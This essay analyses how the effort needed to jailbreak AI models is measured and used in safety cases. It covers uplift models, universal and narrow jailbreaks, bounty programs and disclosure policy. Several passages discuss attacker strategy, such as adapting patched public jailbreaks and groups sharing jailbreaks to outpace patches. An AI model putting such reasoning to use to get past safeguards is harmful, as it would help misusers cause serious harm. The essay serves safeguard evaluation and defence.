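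Much of the human effort behind an automated attack goes into writing the program beforehand. Suppose a team spends 1,000 hours writing a program that breaks a system overnight, with one hour of supervision and $200 of queries. The first break took 1,001 hours of human work. If the program also works on a second system, that break takes one more hour, and someone who obtains a copy needs only an hour to break either system. All three figures are correct, even though the two systems may be equally robust. The 1,000 hours still matter for an attacker who has to write the program, and few people may be able to write one.

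A cost in dollars can combine human labor and computation, but only if testers count both. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of random search from queries alone. An experienced red-teamer also assembled attacks on Grok 4.5 by hand, and 77% of those candidates were universal, so the first or second would usually have been enough. Almost all of the cost would have been the red-teamer's time, which the leaderboard doesn't include. The random search needed about 16 candidates but no expert to choose them. The two approaches found much the same weak points, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

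Dollar figures depend on what developers charge. If a company doubled the price of its model, the measured cost of jailbreaking it would double even if the safeguards stayed the same. Testers can avoid this problem by also reporting the number of queries. If they report the hours spent building the attack separately from those spent running it, readers can tell whether a system was jailbroken sooner because it was weaker or because the attacker already had a finished program.

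## Using effort figures in a safety argument

In the invented campaign with 100 red-teamers, Ana found a jailbreak after 30 hours. The company can't judge from that figure alone whether its system is safe to release. Thirty hours of work may put off someone who wants an answer tonight, but not someone who plans to spend six months on a weapon. The harm also depends on how many people would try, whether they have Ana's skill, and how much of the weapon project one jailbreak would help them complete. Once someone finds a jailbreak, others may copy it, or the developer may block it.

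*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* shows how a developer could combine these facts into an estimate of annual harm. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum, Robert Kirk and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI Security Institute, wrote theirs for a hypothetical developer that must keep the expected harm from its assistant below a chosen threshold.

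### From a red team's hours to annual risk

The attacker in this safety case is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents every stage of such an attempt, and keep it from the people who build the safeguards. Red-teamers then try to get the requests answered, in any order. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer) and plots how many requests each red-teamer has gotten fulfilled after each hour of work.

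The curve of answers obtained over time contains more information than the time to the first jailbreak. If the curve stays flat for 30 hours and then rises sharply, the red-teamer has probably found a universal jailbreak. If it rises slowly and steadily, each answer is taking new work.

Real bans would interrupt the test, so the developer only tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, and adds time to their totals for each ban. A second red team measures how long it takes to open a new account despite the identity checks, which determines how much time to add. If a new account took ten hours and a red-teamer would have been banned four times, the developer would add 40 hours to her total. The developer combines the adjusted curves into *E*(*r*), the time an attacker has to spend evading the safeguards to get *r* requests answered. This time varies from person to person, so *E*(*r*)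 is a distribution.

Clymer and colleagues want the red-teamers to be more capable than novices on average, so that the measured times are, if anything, too short. The developer they describe hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. The contractors may not hold shares in the company. They can use whatever a novice could, including a cash budget and jailbreaks sold on black markets. These measures should make their times a cautious estimate for the average novice, though perhaps not for the most talented of several thousand.

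The next step is an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year (*a*), the average damage per success (*D*), the probability density of the time people are willing to invest (*f*), and the chance of success after time *t* (*p*). The annual risk is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The integral averages the chance of success over people who give up at different times. The developer needs this risk for a world without the assistant and for one with the guarded assistant, and the difference between them is the harm that the assistant adds. (The paper's printed formula for the world without an assistant uses the success curve for an unguarded one, evidently a misprint.)

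To get the success curve for the guarded assistant, the developer starts from the unguarded one and delays it. If a novice can make use of *Q* answers a day, an unguarded assistant supplies *r* answers in *r*/*Q* days, and the safeguards add *E*(*r*). With *p*ᵤ for the unguarded assistant and *p*ₛ for the one with safeguards,

*p*ₛ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ᵤ(*r*/*Q*).

The attacker makes the same progress as before, but later. In this model, safeguards prevent harm only because some people give up during the delay.

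### A shorter time to first jailbreak can be safer

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the model uses a red team's hours. Each year 100 people start a harmful project, and every 30 days half of those still working give up. Anyone who finishes has a 10% chance of success. Finishing takes 150 days without an assistant. With an unguarded assistant, it takes 30 days, because the project requires 90 answers and the attacker gets three a day. Safeguards add to these 30 days the time attackers spend evading them, at six hours of work a day.

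| Assistant | Time to first jailbreak | Days to finish | People who last that long | Successes a year | Successes added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 150 | 3 | 0.31 | – |
| Unguarded | None needed | 30 | 50 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Guarded, with a universal jailbreak that takes 30 hours | 30 hours | 35 | 45 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Guarded, with a universal jailbreak that takes 300 hours | 300 hours | 80 | 16 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
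| Guarded, with a new jailbreak needed for every answer | 6 hours | 120 | 6 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

The system for which an attacker needs a new jailbreak for every answer is jailbroken first, after only six hours, but it adds the fewest successes. The system with the 30-hour universal jailbreak adds about 13 times as many, because its attacker spends the 30 hours once and then works almost as fast as if there were no safeguards. At $10 million of damage per success, the first system would add about $3 million of damage a year and the second about $41 million. A developer that ranked them by time to first jailbreak would therefore choose the wrong one.

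Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they include no sensitivity analysis. The formula itself shows that doubling the number of attempts or the damage per success doubles the added harm. For a well-guarded system, other inputs matter more. Take the system that needs a new jailbreak for every answer, which adds 0.31 successes a year:

- If half the attackers gave up every 60 days instead of every 30, it would add 0.73.
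- If each jailbreak took three hours instead of six, it would add 1.46.
- If the project took 120 days without an assistant instead of 150, it would add none.

The added harm here is a small difference between two uncertain numbers, so an expert's guess about how people would manage without AI can matter as much as the red team's measurements. A jailbreak campaign can't provide that guess or show how long real attackers would keep trying.

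The model also assumes that novices keep making the same requests in the same order, however much the safeguards delay them. If evading the safeguards took 12 hours per answer, the project would take 210 days, 60 more than without the assistant. The formula would then imply that the assistant prevents harm. Real attackers would presumably stop using it, so a sensible estimate of the added harm is zero.

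### When a universal jailbreak becomes public

The paper's own numerical illustration simulates a sudden failure of the safeguards. Novices start their attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, somebody releases a universal jailbreak, and from then on the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. People who are partway through keep their progress. In the example above, someone who needs a new jailbreak for every answer and already has 60 of the 90 answers would finish in 10 more days instead of 40.

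In the simulation, the risk climbs after the release and eventually settles at a higher level. It takes three months to cross the hypothetical developer's threshold. The developer has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it acts in time even if no repair is possible.

The three months come from example settings on the paper's companion website, and Clymer and colleagues describe the one month as arbitrary, so neither period is a finding about real systems. The result depends heavily on how long a harmful project takes and how far below the threshold the risk was before the release. If an attacker with a universal jailbreak could cause large-scale harm within days, a month would be far too slow. The paper leaves such fast threats as an open question.

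The simulation also assumes that the release doesn't change how many people try, or when. That seems doubtful, because an easy public method could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The risk would then cross the threshold sooner. The printed pseudo-code, however, appears to overstate the risk. It adds the chance of success built up before the release to a figure that already includes it, so someone with a 2% chance would jump to 4% at once. If the simulation ran that way, the true delay would be longer than three months.

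### The first break and the copies

A discovery time is how long one person took to find a jailbreak. Someone who gets the finished jailbreak from that person may need only minutes to use it. The uplift model treats attempts as independent, which is no longer true once attackers share jailbreaks.

Anthropic's draft severity scale rates discoverability separately from "ease of weaponization", which is how easily someone who already has the technique can turn it into an attack. A jailbreak that took months to find but works on the first try would rate zero for discoverability and high for ease of weaponization. Hours to first jailbreak bear only on discoverability, and only until someone posts the technique online.

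Publishing a jailbreak also alerts the developer. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks for their tests because they expected companies to have patched the exact versions that were widely shared. The adapted versions still produced universal jailbreaks of two of the four models, so blocking a published prompt may leave the idea behind it usable. Private sharing is worse for the developer because the jailbreak spreads without alerting them. The developer in the safety case therefore pays bounties, and also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

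A threat model of novices who work alone doesn't describe an organised group, which needs only one capable member to find a method and teach it to the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

How much sharing matters depends on how fast the developer responds. In the earlier example, a universal jailbreak that takes 30 hours to find adds five days to a 30-day project if the developer does nothing. If the developer blocks each jailbreak after one day of use, the attacker gets three answers from each and needs 30 jailbreaks. Finding them takes 150 days, so the project takes 180, longer than working without the assistant. If blocking takes two weeks, she needs only three jailbreaks and finishes in 45 days. In June 2026, Anthropic took roughly two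 weeks to build a classifier against the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported, though customers couldn't use the model in the meantime.

If 30 attackers each find one jailbreak and share it, and the group uses them one at a time, each person spends five days searching and 30 days on the project. Everyone finishes in 35 days despite the daily patches. These calculations assume that a patch stops one jailbreak and makes the next no harder to find. A better patch might block a whole family of jailbreaks, and an attacker might get faster with practice.

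### What a frozen test leaves out

Testers often keep a system unchanged during a campaign so that everyone attacks the same version. The 30-hour figure from such a test would understate the protection in the example with daily patches, because it leaves out the time needed to find the other 29 jailbreaks. It would overstate the protection against someone who joins a group that shares jailbreaks.

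A frozen test also leaves out bans and investigations. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can study jailbreaks, which may let it catch an attack that the classifiers missed. But these measures aren't fully separate from the classifiers. In the safety case, the classifiers log the requests they block, and repeated suspicious requests lead to a ban. An attacker who doesn't trigger the classifiers also avoids that route to a ban, so a developer shouldn't add the full delay from bans to that attacker's time.

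The rules of the test affect how much red-teamers benefit from feedback. Clymer and colleagues describe three options. The developer can penalise each wrong submission heavily, just as a mistake would set back a real project. It can let red-teamers submit freely, perhaps once every five minutes, and tell them their score. Or it can give them the correct answers in advance, so they can immediately see where the model went wrong. The paper uses free submission, as it reports an Anthropic bounty also did. Penalties would be more realistic, but they work only if red-teamers don't already know the answers, and red-teamers will eventually learn them in a continuing test.

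An effort figure measured before release describes the system only at the time of the test. Attackers carry on after a red-teaming campaign ends, new techniques may appear, and far more people will use the released system than tested it. The safety case therefore has red-teamers keep working after the release and watch the internet for new methods, as a novice might.

### How developers use the figures

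The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for a developer:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers the developer has in mind, and any assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that limit who gets access and those that keep the protection working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient, with third parties either producing it or checking it.
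4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify release, and ideally publish the reasoning, redacted if necessary.

Hours to first jailbreak belong in the third step. Whether 30 hours is enough depends on the requirement in the first step, and the steps include no minimum that suits every system. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example safety case as one way to derive a minimum from a chosen level of risk.

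Companies mostly use the figures more loosely. When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic defended the release in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It cited thousands of hours of red-teaming by the US government, the institute, private organisations and its own staff, none of whom had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to produce, and it expected somebody to find a universal one eventually.

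Anthropic says the government's evidence was only a narrow jailbreak. If that is right, the testing hours are evidence about a different kind of jailbreak from the one in dispute. They support the claim that universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 were hard to find, but they can't settle whether a narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model. Anthropic's statement also doesn't break down the hours by tester, so outsiders can't tell how many came from experts.

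After the dispute, Anthropic committed to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. In the uplift model, a faster response can matter more than a longer search for a jailbreak, as the difference between 45 and 180 days shows.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers throughout the chain. On that view, the time to a first jailbreak measures only how long it takes to get past the first barrier. To put numbers on this argument, OpenAI would need to measure the time to get through the whole chain and check whether one jailbreak gets an attacker past several barriers at once.

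OpenAI also reproduces jailbreaks that people report, fixes them and tests again. It used the institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in a similar way, to learn what to repair. It did not treat the six hours as a threshold that the model had to meet.

An effort figure may also no longer apply after the model is updated. In August 2026, OpenAI released updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna with the same safeguards as the July versions, which stayed in use in some products. Keeping the same classifiers doesn't guarantee that a new model will be as resistant to jailbreaks, because the model's own refusals are part of the protection. A developer that applies an earlier figure to a new version should at least test whether the refusals have changed.

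A continuing bounty can avoid this problem. Participants in Anthropic's program attack a free copy of its most advanced model, which is protected by the classifiers currently in use. One stated aim is to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects vulnerabilities. Such a program could measure how long a jailbreak keeps working after its first use and how long it takes to find the next one. In the patching example, whether an attacker finishes in 35 days or 180 depends on those two times.

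Anthropic's bounty terms don't promise to publish either. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, object to the non-disclosure agreements that such programs require, and to companies grading the severity of submissions themselves. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to give submissions low severity grades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports and publish, for each model, the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time taken to fix them. They make an exception for Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which pays nothing but requires no non-disclosure agreement and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing.

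### For and against measuring effort

The best reason to measure effort is that attackers have limited time and money. *Helpful to a Fault* criticises the usual success rate for ignoring the effort an attack takes. A safeguard that everyone can eventually break may still prevent harm if many people give up first. In the table above, raising the time needed for a universal jailbreak from 30 hours to 300 cuts the added successes by more than two-thirds, although both systems would fail a test of whether anyone can break them. Developers can also work on increasing the effort required while perfect safeguards remain out of reach.

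A single number of hours suggests more precision than the evidence supports. If discovery times follow an exponential distribution, one observed time of 30 hours gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of about 8 to 1,200 hours. The table's 30-hour and 300-hour systems both fall within that range, yet one adds three times as much harm as the other. The calculation also ignores that the 30 hours came from the only participant who succeeded.

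An effort figure also depends on whom the organisers invited and what instructions they gave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risk doesn't mean the risk is low. It lists the red team's members, their instructions, the number of rounds and the available tools among the factors that can change the outcome. A company can report a longer time without a successful jailbreak by inviting weaker attackers, and readers couldn't tell from the total.

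These objections apply most strongly to a single published total, and less to a comparison in which the same people attack two versions under the same rules, since many of the errors then affect both. To support an absolute claim, such as a claim that a system is safe to release, the developer also needs the rest of the uplift model. Using cautious values for every input doesn't solve the problem because, as Clymer and colleagues note, evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf". A developer could then hold back a system that would have added little harm.

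### What a report has to state

Readers can judge an effort figure only if they know how the developer obtained it. The table shows what the company in the invented campaign would have to publish alongside its figure of 3,000 hours. The table's additional details are also invented.

| Item | Entry for the invented campaign |
|---|---|
| Criterion | One strategy that gets at least six of eight questions answered, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers |
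| Clock | Hours that participants recorded themselves, including planning: 3,000 in total before the break and 30 for the finder, over five days |
| Exposure per person | 100 people with 30 hours each, of whom 15 were full-time red-teamers |
| Access | Programming interface to the version for release and a description of its classifiers, with no bans or patches during the campaign |
| Feedback | An automated score for every submission, at most one every five minutes |
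| Incentives | $20,000 for the first break, nothing for partial success |
| Exclusions | One report from the third day that met the criterion because of a software error |
| Refusal rate | 0.1% of ordinary traffic |
| Breaks found outside the campaign | One, by an expert team after 50 hours |

With these entries, a reader who thinks software errors count can move the first break to the third day. A reader worried about professionals can see that they contributed only 450 of the 3,000 hours, and that nobody worked for more than 30 hours. The refusal rate shows that the company could offer the system to customers.

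The developer needs to keep updating the entry for breaks found outside the campaign for as long as the system is in use, so it needs a way to learn about them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI through the address the company gives for such problems, and received only an automated reply. A developer that doesn't read such reports can't know whether its entry is correct. The developer should also state whether a non-disclosure agreement stops participants from correcting the entry.
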